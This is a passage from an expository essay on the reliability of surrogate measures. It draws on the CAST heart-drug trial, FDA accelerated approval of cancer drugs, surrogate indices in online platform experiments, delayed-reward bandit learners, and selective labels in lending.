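| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

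Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The trial's independent safety board saw the interim data on 11 April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs that month. Maloney (1989) writes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the board was surprised.

The FDA had already approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones with symptoms, and their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. It isn't clear how many of those people resembled the patients in the trial. For every 10,000 who did, the trial's rates imply about 460 extra deaths in ten months.

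NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Most of the remaining excess deaths came from other heart problems, especially shock after a new heart attack. But the two groups had similar rates of non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks, so investigators who tracked only these would have had no warning of the higher death rate.

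The trial continued with moricizine, in patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the protocol to compare the drug with placebo from the first dose. In the original trial, patients had taken their first doses openly, before randomisation and without a placebo group, so the comparison would have missed any deaths that encainide or flecainide caused in the first days of treatment. In the first two weeks of the moricizine part, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who took placebo or nothing. The investigators stopped this part early as well.

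Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older class of heart drugs, improve survival after a heart attack in patients with these arrhythmias, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing the extra beats. Someone who ranked heart drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats could therefore have preferred the drugs that killed patients to beta blockers.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen and colleagues named this kind of failure the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). In this paradox, a treatment makes outcomes worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes.

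This happens most simply when the treatment affects the outcome by two paths. Suppose frequent extra beats add 2 percentage points to the one-year risk of death, and a drug cuts the share of patients who have them from 75% to 25%. By reducing extra beats, the surrogate, the drug lowers the average risk of death by 1 point (half of 2). But also suppose the drug adds 3 points to everyone's risk by a path unrelated to extra beats.

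| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Share with frequent extra beats | 75% | 25% |
| Risk of death with frequent extra beats | 4% | 7% |
| Risk of death without them | 2% | 5% |
| Overall risk of death | 3.5% | 5.5% |

The total effect is the sum of the two paths:

$$-1+3=+2\ \text{percentage points.}$$

Within each column, patients without frequent extra beats are less likely to die, so the surrogate predicts death in both the treated and untreated groups. Prentice's condition still fails, because these patients have a 2% risk of death if untreated and a 5% risk if treated.

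Now suppose a learner has a 4% limit on the risk of death and judges the drug by extra beats alone. It uses the death risks of untreated patients with and without frequent extra beats to predict a 2.5% risk under treatment, so it certifies the drug, whose true risk is 5.5%. Adding a margin for harm outside the surrogate could prevent this, but the margin would have to be at least 1.5 percentage points, and its size can't be estimated from measurements of extra beats.

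The drugs in the trial may have caused deaths through a similar second path. Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, which carry the current that spreads each beat through the heart. This slows the signal, making it more likely to circle an area of damaged muscle and set it off repeatedly. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, explain that the signal can keep circling only if the loop is longer than the signal's speed multiplied by the time the muscle takes to recover. At 50 cm a second and a quarter of a second to recover, the loop has to be longer than 12.5 cm. If a drug halves the speed, a loop of 6.5 cm is long enough. This is a leading explanation for the deaths but not an established one, and Lane and Tinker also mention poor blood supply and a build-up of the drugs in the body.

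*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reproduces three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggests asking about any surrogate. The first is whether the treatment has a harmful second path to the outcome. The second is whether the surrogate and the outcome merely share a cause. If damaged heart muscle produces both extra beats and sudden death, suppressing the beats does not improve survival, and even a slight side effect makes the drug harmful on balance. The third is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the people for whom the surrogate matters. A drug might remove harmless extra beats from 90 patients and cause dangerous ones in 10 others, and the average would still improve.

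Meeting Prentice's condition doesn't rule out the paradox either. Suppose the risk of death depends only on how many extra beats a patient has, and is 1% with none, 2% with 10 an hour and 20% with 100 an hour. Every untreated patient has 10 an hour. A drug eliminates the extra beats in 92% of patients and raises them to 100 an hour in the other 8%. The average falls from 10 to 8, but the risk of death rises from 2% to about 2.5%. Ruling this out requires that the drug improve the whole distribution of the surrogate, and that a better surrogate value mean a lower risk at every level.

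### Trusting a surrogate with a new drug

Researchers can check a surrogate only in a trial that also measures the true outcome, but they then want to use it in a new trial that doesn't. Hsiao and colleagues point out that even if a surrogate passes every test in the old trial, this protects patients in the new one only if its relation to the true outcome is exactly the same in both, which they consider unlikely.

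Their alternative is to work out how different the relation would have to be for the new treatment to do harm. They take the relation from the old trial, generate many altered versions of it, and apply each version to the surrogate values from the new trial. The share of versions in which the treatment is harmful is what they call the *resilience probability*. (Despite the name, a high value is bad.)

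In a much simplified version, a new drug lowers the risk of death by 1 percentage point through its surrogate. Its effect outside the surrogate is unknown, so the researchers draw it from a bell curve centred on zero. The drug is harmful in about 2% of draws if the curve's standard deviation is half a point, and in 31% if it is 2 points. The new trial doesn't show which standard deviation is right, so the result depends on a judgement about how much drugs differ in their effects outside the surrogate.

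Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extend the method to a set of completed studies, so that several past trials can inform that judgement. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, show that such comparisons have to assume the available trials are a random sample from some population of trials. If a surrogate works well in that population, its use may be justified in another trial from the same population, but they warn that it may not be justified for a vaccine with a different mechanism. This is a problem for exploration, because past surrogates are least reliable for drugs that work in new ways, which are also the most informative drugs to try.

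### Three decades of accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA's *accelerated approval* programme has let the agency approve drugs for serious diseases because they improve a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if the trial fails. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and the programme has produced a large record of surrogates that were later checked.

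*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined cancer drug approvals from 1992 to 2022. Each approval covers one use of a drug, called an *indication*, so a single drug can have several approvals. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of these approvals to regular approval, after a median of 3.1 years. For 86 of the 102, the main measure in the original trial was the *response rate*, the share of patients whose cancer shrank by a set amount or disappeared.

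Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer. Those 102 trials cover only the successes, leaving out 30 approvals that had been withdrawn. If none of those 30 lengthened survival, the share falls from 33% to 26%. But a trial can miss a real improvement in survival, especially if patients in the comparison group later take the drug. Quality of life and side effects also matter. On a European scale that combines them with survival, 46 of the 98 trials that Tibau and colleagues could score showed a high benefit.

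Some of the confirmatory trials were weak checks. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers 161 US approvals based on trials in which every patient took the drug. The FDA required the confirmatory trial to measure survival for 39 of them, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died for 45, and the response rate again for 31. A second response rate can confirm that a drug shrinks tumours, but it can't show whether the shrinkage helps patients.

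Du and colleagues count 31 cancer approvals withdrawn by August 2025, 23 of them based on single-arm trials. Those 23 withdrawals took 5.0 years on average, ranging from 1.3 to 10.1. During that time, doctors could keep prescribing the drugs for uses that nobody had confirmed. Another 18 approvals had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials without a result.

The wait for a withdrawal is shorter if the confirmatory trial is already running when the drug is approved. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, found a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years when the trial was already running and 7.3 years when it wasn't. Part of the difference could be that better-organised manufacturers start their trials sooner, but a trial that starts later will probably also finish later. In December 2022 Congress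 let the FDA require manufacturers to start these trials before approval.

### What early access gained

All this has to be weighed against what patients would have lost by waiting. Someone with advanced cancer may not live the three years a confirmatory trial takes. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much patients gained from early access through Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. It covered 90 indications that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

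About 179,000 people took these drugs during the early-access period, and 45% of them took one that lengthened survival. Naci and colleagues estimate a total gain of 76,164 years of life, or about five months per person. Patients would have lost this substantial benefit under a rule of waiting for proof. But 68% of the gain came from just three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, and about 30,000 people took drugs for uses that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew.

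Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained overall, $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These estimates come from a model that extrapolates survival curves from the median survival in trials. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, the model assumed the one with a survival benefit, which favours the programme. The study measures only survival and spending, so it doesn't count non-fatal side effects.

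The case for the programme is strongest if nobody can tell in advance which few drugs will matter, because the FDA then has to approve many to get the three. But early results have some predictive value. Tibau and colleagues found that approvals with a low initial score on the European scale had 4.6 times the odds of later withdrawal. A stricter threshold could therefore have kept out some of the failures, but also some successes, since 62 of the 102 approvals that the FDA later converted had started with a low score.

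### Surrogates for benefit and surrogates for harm

The cancer record covers surrogates for *benefit*, such as tumour shrinkage as a stand-in for longer life. When such a surrogate fails, the usual result is a drug that has side effects and doesn't help. Of the 23 withdrawals that Du and colleagues examined, 16 followed a failure to confirm a benefit and two followed concerns about safety. We therefore can't use the record to estimate how often an early measure of harm will miss the harm.

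In most of these approvals, the evidence on harm was direct but limited. Of the 161 single-arm trials, 85 had fewer than 100 patients, while Du and colleagues say at least 300 are needed to describe a drug's common side effects. The trials also had no comparison group. If every patient in the heart trial had taken encainide or flecainide, investigators would have seen well-suppressed extra beats and a 7.7% death rate, which they could easily have mistaken for the normal rate after a heart attack. They recognized the harm because the death rate on placebo was only 3.0%. Yet of the 201 follow-up requirements that the FDA attached to these 161 approvals, 154 concerned benefit alone, 34 concerned both benefit and safety, and only 3 concerned safety alone.

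Extra heartbeats served as a surrogate for both benefit and harm. Doctors took fewer extra beats as a sign that the drug was working and that the patient was in less danger of dying. A harm limit depends on the second use, which requires the stronger assumption that the surrogate captures every important path by which the action could do damage. If a surrogate for benefit misses a path, the treatment may turn out better than expected, as beta blockers did.

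Heart doctors also use a surrogate for harm. The *QT interval*, measured from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, reflects how long the ventricles take to recover after each beat. A long interval signals a risk of a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes. Lane and Tinker describe the SWORD trial, which effectively set a harm limit on the interval. Patients with weakened hearts after a heart attack took d-sotalol, a drug that lengthens the interval. Investigators doubled the dose if the interval, corrected for heart rate, was below 520 milliseconds, and continued the higher dose if it stayed below 560.

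The investigators stopped the trial early because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Lane and Tinker write that QT intervals as long as the trial allowed would be "inconceivable in a modern trial", so the limit may have been too high. But they also question the common assumption that arrhythmias caused most of the extra deaths. If some had another cause, a lower limit might not have prevented them.

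Regulators later adopted guidelines for testing whether new drugs lengthen the QT interval or block the potassium channel that most often causes it to lengthen. According to Lane and Tinker, these tests have been effective at keeping drugs that cause torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, off the market. The tests also flag drugs that would have been safe, and some of those never reach patients. Because the tests screen for only one kind of dangerous rhythm, a drug that killed by slowing the heart's signal could still pass them. Regulators and drug companies have since backed a proposal to test several ion channels and combine the results in a computer model of the heart.

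## Online platforms and short experiments

Online platforms depend on early measurements as much as drug regulators do, and they run far more experiments. A platform with over ten million monthly users typically runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 a year, most lasting three days to three months. These figures come from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In each experiment, or *A/B test*, the platform shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else in the test. A typical problem is to use only the clicks, likes and return visits from the first seven days to predict how a new way of ranking posts will affect the number of daily users in six months.

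Platforms sometimes keep a test running for months or years, so they have some evidence of how often the early effect was the opposite of the long-term one.

### The surrogate index

A platform usually has plenty of old data on how users behaved early on and whether they stayed. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such data to combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. The new experiment records each person's treatment and early measurements, but not the late outcome. The old data include early measurements and late outcomes, but needn't include anyone's treatment.

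The analyst starts with the old data and fits a model that predicts the late outcome $Y$ from the early measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$. This prediction is the *surrogate index*:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y\mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{old data}\,\big].$$

The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment and compares the two groups. If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated long-term effect is

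$$\hat\tau=\text{average of }\mu(S_i,X_i)\text{ among the treated}-\text{average of }\mu(S_i,X_i)\text{ among the rest}.$$

Suppose that in the old data, each extra active day in the first week goes with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of still using the service after six months, and each hidden post goes with a 4-point lower chance. A new ranking raises the average number of active days by 0.2 and of hidden posts by 0.1. The predicted effect on six-month retention is 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 percentage points. The weights come from the old data, so nobody had to decide how many hidden posts cancel out an active day.

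The estimate is right only if assignment in the experiment is random, at least among people with the same background characteristics. Prentice's condition must also hold, meaning that the treatment adds no information about the late outcome once the early measurements and background are known. Finally, the relationship between early measurements and late outcomes must be the same in the old and new data, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. They point out that earlier work relied on comparability without stating it. The two datasets can't be used to test these assumptions, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome for the same person.

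A clickbait advertisement breaks the last two assumptions. In old data from informative advertisements, many people who click go on to buy. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone predicts sales that never happen. Adding the time each person spends on the seller's website should reduce the error, and Athey and colleagues recommend using many early measurements so that fewer paths from treatment to outcome go unmeasured. But if a change affects people later without altering any of the early measurements, the estimated effect is zero.

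### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside, researchers followed 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them, using 13,725 people from three other Californian sites as the old data.

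| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimates the nine-year result to within 0.3 points. Assuming instead that the early effect would last gives almost twice the true figure, because the programme's effect faded.

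With one quarter of data, though, the index is badly wrong but looks very precise. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, well below the interval for the true effect. The standard error covers only chance variation, not the error from the failure of Prentice's condition. Athey and colleagues could check the condition because they had the late outcomes. Among people with the same outcomes in the first three quarters, those in the programme still did markedly differently later from those outside it. Without nine years of follow-up, nobody could have known that six quarters were enough and three weren't. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results, for use with similar programmes.

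Job training also differs from most platform changes in that it ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier surrogate methods dealt with the long-term effects of short-term treatments. A new ranking algorithm keeps acting on users after the first week, so its effect can't all pass through first-week behaviour.

### Busy people and free time

Old data can also mislead because early and late behaviour share a cause. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily in their first week and are still using it months later, but a change that gets someone to use the service more doesn't give them more free time.

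*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows the size of the error with a small example. Let $U$ be a person's free time, and let $T$ be 1 for people who get the change and 0 for the rest. Early use is $S=T+U$ and later use is $Y=S+U$. In data from before the change, $S$ equals $U$, so $Y=2S$, and each extra hour of early use predicts two extra hours later. The change raises early use by one hour, so the index predicts a gain of two hours. The true gain is one hour, so the estimate is twice the true effect even though the whole effect passes through early use.

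*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like this lead to overestimates, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention. Some direct evidence comes from a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Researchers then tried to recover the results using observational methods. Sigerson and colleagues report that these methods often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign, even with many control variables.

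Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, propose correcting the error with two imperfect measures of the hidden cause. For job training, the hidden cause might be ability, and the measures might be a test score from before the course and a survey of soft skills after it. Adjusting for the test score alone removes only part of the error, because the score measures ability imperfectly. If ability is the only reason the score and the survey agree among people with the same background and early employment, the strength of that agreement shows how much of ability the score misses. The analyst can then enlarge the adjustment to match. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary surrogate index was biased.

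Hung and Chen's method replaces one untestable assumption with others, since the analyst must now assume that the two measures are related only through the hidden cause. It still requires that the treatment has no effect that bypasses the early measurements. Encainide and flecainide probably killed people through such an effect, which the method would not have revealed.

### How often the early answer is right

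Most of the workshop's participants weren't very worried about effects that change sign. They thought the published record exaggerates the problem because reversals make better papers. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which 95% of launch decisions would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants also agreed that the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same measure that matters later, is often hard to improve on.

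This is good evidence that short tests usually lead to the same business decision, but much weaker evidence about harm. The Netflix comparison covers only two months, and the 95% figure counts every test equally. If ten of the 200 changes had done lasting damage and the two-week results had missed all ten, agreement would still have been 95%. To set a harm limit, we need to know what share of the harmful changes a short test catches, which overall agreement doesn't measure.

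The known reversals have something in common.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook gave some users fewer quality filters, including those against clickbait | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
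| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

In all four, worse quality raised early activity or better quality lowered it. Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common with changes to quality or relevance signals, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. A platform can insist on longer tests for these changes, which are also the ones where it is most likely to profit at first from treating its users badly.

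An effect can also grow past a limit without changing sign. In Pandora's experiment, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. If a change does 0.6 units of harm at two months and the limit is 1, doubling that harm would exceed the limit. Effects can shrink too. When Pinterest added badges to its app, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the long-run gain was 2.5%.

Long experiments could settle how common this is, but the available ones are unrepresentative. Platforms tend to stop a test early if its effects are very large, and they stop tests of obviously bad changes especially quickly. The tests that run for months therefore mostly involve moderate effects, and more of them concern good changes than bad ones. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is still scarce.

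A surrogate can also stop working because people start to target it. One participant described a team that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises only because of the notification, so it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

### Checking the index against finished outcomes

When users join an experiment over several weeks, the earliest ones finish their observation window while the rest are still pending. An analyst can use these finished outcomes to correct the index. Chen compares the surrogate index with several alternatives, including one called PPI++ that makes this correction:

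$$\hat\tau=\hat\tau_{\text{actual, finished}}+\lambda\big(\hat\tau_{\text{predicted, everyone}}-\hat\tau_{\text{predicted, finished}}\big).$$

Suppose the predicted effect is 2.0 for everyone and 2.2 for the finished users, whose actual effect is 1.2. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 1.2 + 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.0, half the 2.0 that the index alone would give. The early measurements now only adjust for differences between the finished users and everyone else, so an error in the prediction model mostly cancels out.

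In Chen's simulations, the surrogate index was much more precise than PPI++ when Prentice's condition held. When the condition failed, the index's 95% intervals usually missed the true effect. An analyst can test whether the two estimates disagree, but the test often misses moderate violations that are large enough to make the intervals highly unreliable. On data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 24.9% and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time, yet the test detected a disagreement in just 11% of trials. The test did detect the violation in an advertising dataset with 14 million users. More data doesn't solve the problem, because although it makes smaller violations detectable, it also narrows the intervals, so smaller violations are enough to make them miss the true effect.

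Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis, provided that the users whose follow-up is complete resemble a random sample of all users and enough of them have had the outcome. In one sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. Rare harms would cause the same problem. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, take a similar approach when there are several possible surrogates. They choose among the resulting estimates by comparing them with one that doesn't assume Prentice's condition. Both methods need some observed late outcomes, and for harm that takes two years to appear, the first of these arrive after two years.

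A platform that has completed many experiments can also learn from those experiments instead of from individual users. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, use 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash to predict a new change's effect on day 55 from its effects over the first 20 days. They find the past experiments whose early effects were most similar and fit a regression of late effects on early ones within that group. This doesn't require Prentice's condition, because if changes of a certain kind usually do damage that bypasses the early measurements, that damage is already part of the day-55 effects measured in past experiments.

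The method needs relevant experiments to learn from. If a platform stopped its worst experiments in the first week, they have no measured day-55 effect and can't be used.

### A podcast recommender with a two-month reward

A learner can use early measurements to decide what to try next, as well as to judge a finished experiment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to treat. Rules trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. A rule trained on a surrogate index gave results similar to one trained on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

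Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to. Its reward is the number of days a person plays a podcast during the 60 days after discovering it. A podcast released last week has no complete rewards yet. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) built a learner that uses each day of listening as it arrives.

For each podcast, the learner estimates average engagement on each of the 60 days after discovery. Its prior, based on 200 earlier podcasts, describes the typical pattern and how strongly early days predict later ones. When a day's data come in, a *Bayesian filter* updates all 60 estimates, including those for days that haven't happened yet. A listener on day 10 contributes ten days of data, and the filter predicts the other fifty. TITE-CRM similarly gives partial weight to patients who haven't finished follow-up, but its statisticians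 have to assume when toxicities appear, while Spotify can estimate the timing from millions of complete histories.

Suppose podcasts average 8 listening days with a standard deviation of 3, and first-week engagement has a correlation of 0.9 with the full reward. A new podcast is one standard deviation above average in its first week, measured over enough listeners that sampling noise is negligible. The filter predicts 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 10.7 days, with a remaining standard deviation of 1.3. If the correlation were 0.5, it would predict 9.5 days with a standard deviation of 2.6, close to the 3 days before the podcast came out.

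The learner chooses podcasts by *Thompson sampling*. For each podcast, it draws one plausible set of 60 numbers from its current probability distribution, then recommends the podcast whose draw has the highest reward. A podcast whose numbers are still uncertain will sometimes get a high draw, so the learner tries it. As the uncertainty shrinks, the learner stops recommending podcasts that are probably worse.

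Zhang and colleagues define the *value of progressive feedback*, $V$, as the amount of information that partial results add about a podcast's average reward, beyond what the complete results already provide. They prove that the learner's regret is at most $e^{-V}$ times the bound for a learner that waits for complete rewards, apart from a small rounding term. They work out a simple case with one early and one late outcome, though the formula they print is correct only when a single result is pending. For $n$ complete and $k$ partial results, the same calculation gives

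$$e^{-V}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+n+(1-\rho^2)k}{\sigma^2+n+k}} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the early and late outcomes, and $\sigma^2$ is how much listeners of the same podcast vary, relative to how much podcasts vary. With $\sigma^2$ = 100, no complete results and 10,000 partial ones, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the regret bound to 45% of its original value, while a correlation of 0.5 cuts it only to 87%. A million partial results would barely improve either figure, because $e^{-V}$ cannot fall below $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ while no results are complete. The huge amounts of early data that platforms can gather therefore don't help much if the early outcome is only loosely related to the late one.

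In simulations with real listening data, the new learner did almost as well as one given all 60 days of data immediately. A learner that waited for complete rewards learned nothing for the first 60 days, and one that maximised next-day returns repeated the same mistakes indefinitely. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the prior fitted to earlier podcasts with an uninformative one, the new learner did no better than the one that waited, so nearly all of its advantage came from the data on earlier podcasts.

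Spotify also ran an A/B test over two months. Among recently released podcasts, each recommendation shown led to nearly 30% more discoveries and over 50% more listening days in the following 60 days. Across all podcasts in that part of the app, listening days rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly. Spotify measured the full 60-day outcome in both groups, so this is strong evidence that the filter's predictions were useful. The comparison favored the new system on new podcasts, because the old system predicted how likely each user was to discover a podcast but used the same default estimate of later listening for every podcast without enough history. The tested version ranked podcasts by predicted reward and didn't explore on purpose, so the test supports the filter but didn't measure how well the complete bandit algorithm works in practice.

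### When early observations provably help

Spotify's regret bound relies on a correct prior. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, ask what early observations are worth to a learner that has no prior. In their model, each action immediately produces one of $S$ visible states, such as "clicked and stayed" or "clicked and left". The loss depends only on the state and arrives $d$ rounds later. With $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, and ignoring logarithms, the best possible regret grows like

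$$\sqrt{(K+\min\{S,d\})\,T}\quad\text{if each state's average loss is stable,}$$

$$\sqrt{(K+d)\,T}\quad\text{if it can change arbitrarily.}$$

The second rate is the same as for a learner with no early observations. If a click can mean a satisfied user this month and an irritated one next month, knowing who clicked doesn't help until the losses arrive. The way actions lead to states can change arbitrarily without affecting either rate. Early observations help if the link from state to loss is stable and there are fewer states than rounds of delay.

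A simple algorithm achieves the better rate. Once it has seen at least $d$ losses for a state, it stops waiting for new ones and uses the state's average loss, less a margin for uncertainty. For weekly decisions with two actions, three states and a one-year delay, the rate falls from $7.3\sqrt{T}$ to $2.2\sqrt{T}$. Waiting for the first losses adds about $d\sqrt{S}$ to the regret, and Esposito and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Over 1,000 weeks, leaving out constants, regret is about 232 without early observations and 161 with them, of which 71 comes from the rate and 90 from the initial wait.

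These are the surrogate index's assumptions in another form. The assumption that the loss depends only on the state is Prentice's condition, and the assumption of a stable link is comparability over time. The theorem quantifies how much faster a learner can learn from valid early observations, but does not protect against invalid ones.

### A harm limit in place of a reward

The late outcomes in these platform studies are business measures, such as retention, revenue, watch time and days of listening. People who keep using a service aren't necessarily better off. Facebook's missing quality filters eventually led to lower activity. If users had stayed as active while seeing more clickbait, the same measure would have shown no problem.

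The guarantees for Spotify's learner and for Esposito and colleagues' algorithm concern regret, so either could still harm some users while it learns. Enforcing a harm limit would even require reversing some design choices. For example, Esposito and colleagues' algorithm optimistically subtracts the margin from a state's average loss, while a cautious learner would add it.

In principle, a learner could use a surrogate index to certify that an action's late harm is under a limit. It would predict the late harm from early measurements, then add the usual margin for chance and an allowance for any effect that bypasses those measurements. Athey and colleagues prove that if this direct effect is never larger than some number $c$, and the old and new data are comparable, the index is wrong by at most $c$. With a limit of 1, a predicted harm of 0.3 and a margin of 0.2, the action passes if $c$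 is no more than 0.5. They also show that without such a number, if the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

Past experiments can justify a value of $c$ for ordinary changes. If a platform has followed 300 changes for two years and none had a direct effect above 0.5, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 1% of such changes have an effect that large. At 10,000 experiments a year, up to about 100 changes could still exceed 0.5. The calculation covers only changes from the same pool as the 300, so it provides almost no evidence about a new kind of product or the kind of drastic change that platforms usually stop early.

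Short tests also over-represent the most active users and miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. If an earlier change drove people away, later tests won't include them.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. They don't discuss that an experiment measuring harm can expose people to that harm while it runs. Facebook measured the value of its quality filters by leaving some users with fewer of them for two years. Using a smaller group would have exposed fewer people to the clickbait but made a slow decline harder to detect.

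## Lending and other decisions that hide their own outcomes

A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, however long it waits, whereas a platform that leaves a bad change running for two years can eventually measure its effects. Similarly, a judge who denies bail can't learn whether the defendant would have appeared in court, and an employer can't learn how a rejected candidate would have performed. These outcomes are called *selective labels* because the decision determines whether anyone ever sees the outcome (the label). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. It also cites evidence that testing a credit model on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

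### A mistake that nobody corrects

Suppose a lender refuses any group whose estimated default rate is above 15%. One group's true rate is 10%, but four of its first 20 borrowers default. The chance of four or more defaults is about 13%. The lender now estimates the group's rate at 20% and stops lending to it, so it gets no more data that could correct the estimate.

A lender that underestimates a group's default rate can correct the mistake by continuing to lend. If the true default rate is 20% but only two of the group's first 20 borrowers default, the lender keeps lending and its estimate rises towards 20%. Over time, the errors that remain are overestimates.

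In an ordinary bandit, the learner sees the result of whichever arm it plays. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, explain that a lender learns whether its decision was right only when it approves an applicant, so it never finds out which refusals were wrong.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a bank that wants at least 70% of its loans repaid. The bank first lends only above some credit score, then fits a model to the repayments and uses it to choose later borrowers. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was essentially useless, even with data from thousands of applicants. The paper also proves that a lender that starts out too strict will never reach the best rule unless it later accepts the kinds of people it has refused. This theorem assumes most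 of its conclusion, but the assumption is realistic for learning methods that change only when they find errors in their data, since wrong refusals never appear there.

The lender may not be able to detect the problem from its own statistics. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose initial data left out everyone in one group who had repaid. The group made up 15% of applicants. Over 12 rounds of lending and retraining, the lender approved no one in the group, while a lender with representative data approved 58.6% of it. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked people who would repay above people who would default, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the borrowers each lender could observe, the lender that shut out the group scored slightly higher than the other, at 0.795 compared with 0.779. On all applicants,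 it scored lower, at 0.671 compared with 0.777.

Records of human decisions are also missing some outcomes, which makes it hard to tell whether an AI system would decide better than people do, as D’Amour (2025) discusses in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The comparison is harder still if a judge noticed things about defendants that nobody wrote down. In that case, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data may only narrow a model's accuracy and fairness to a range.

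### Refused outcomes and unrecorded outcomes

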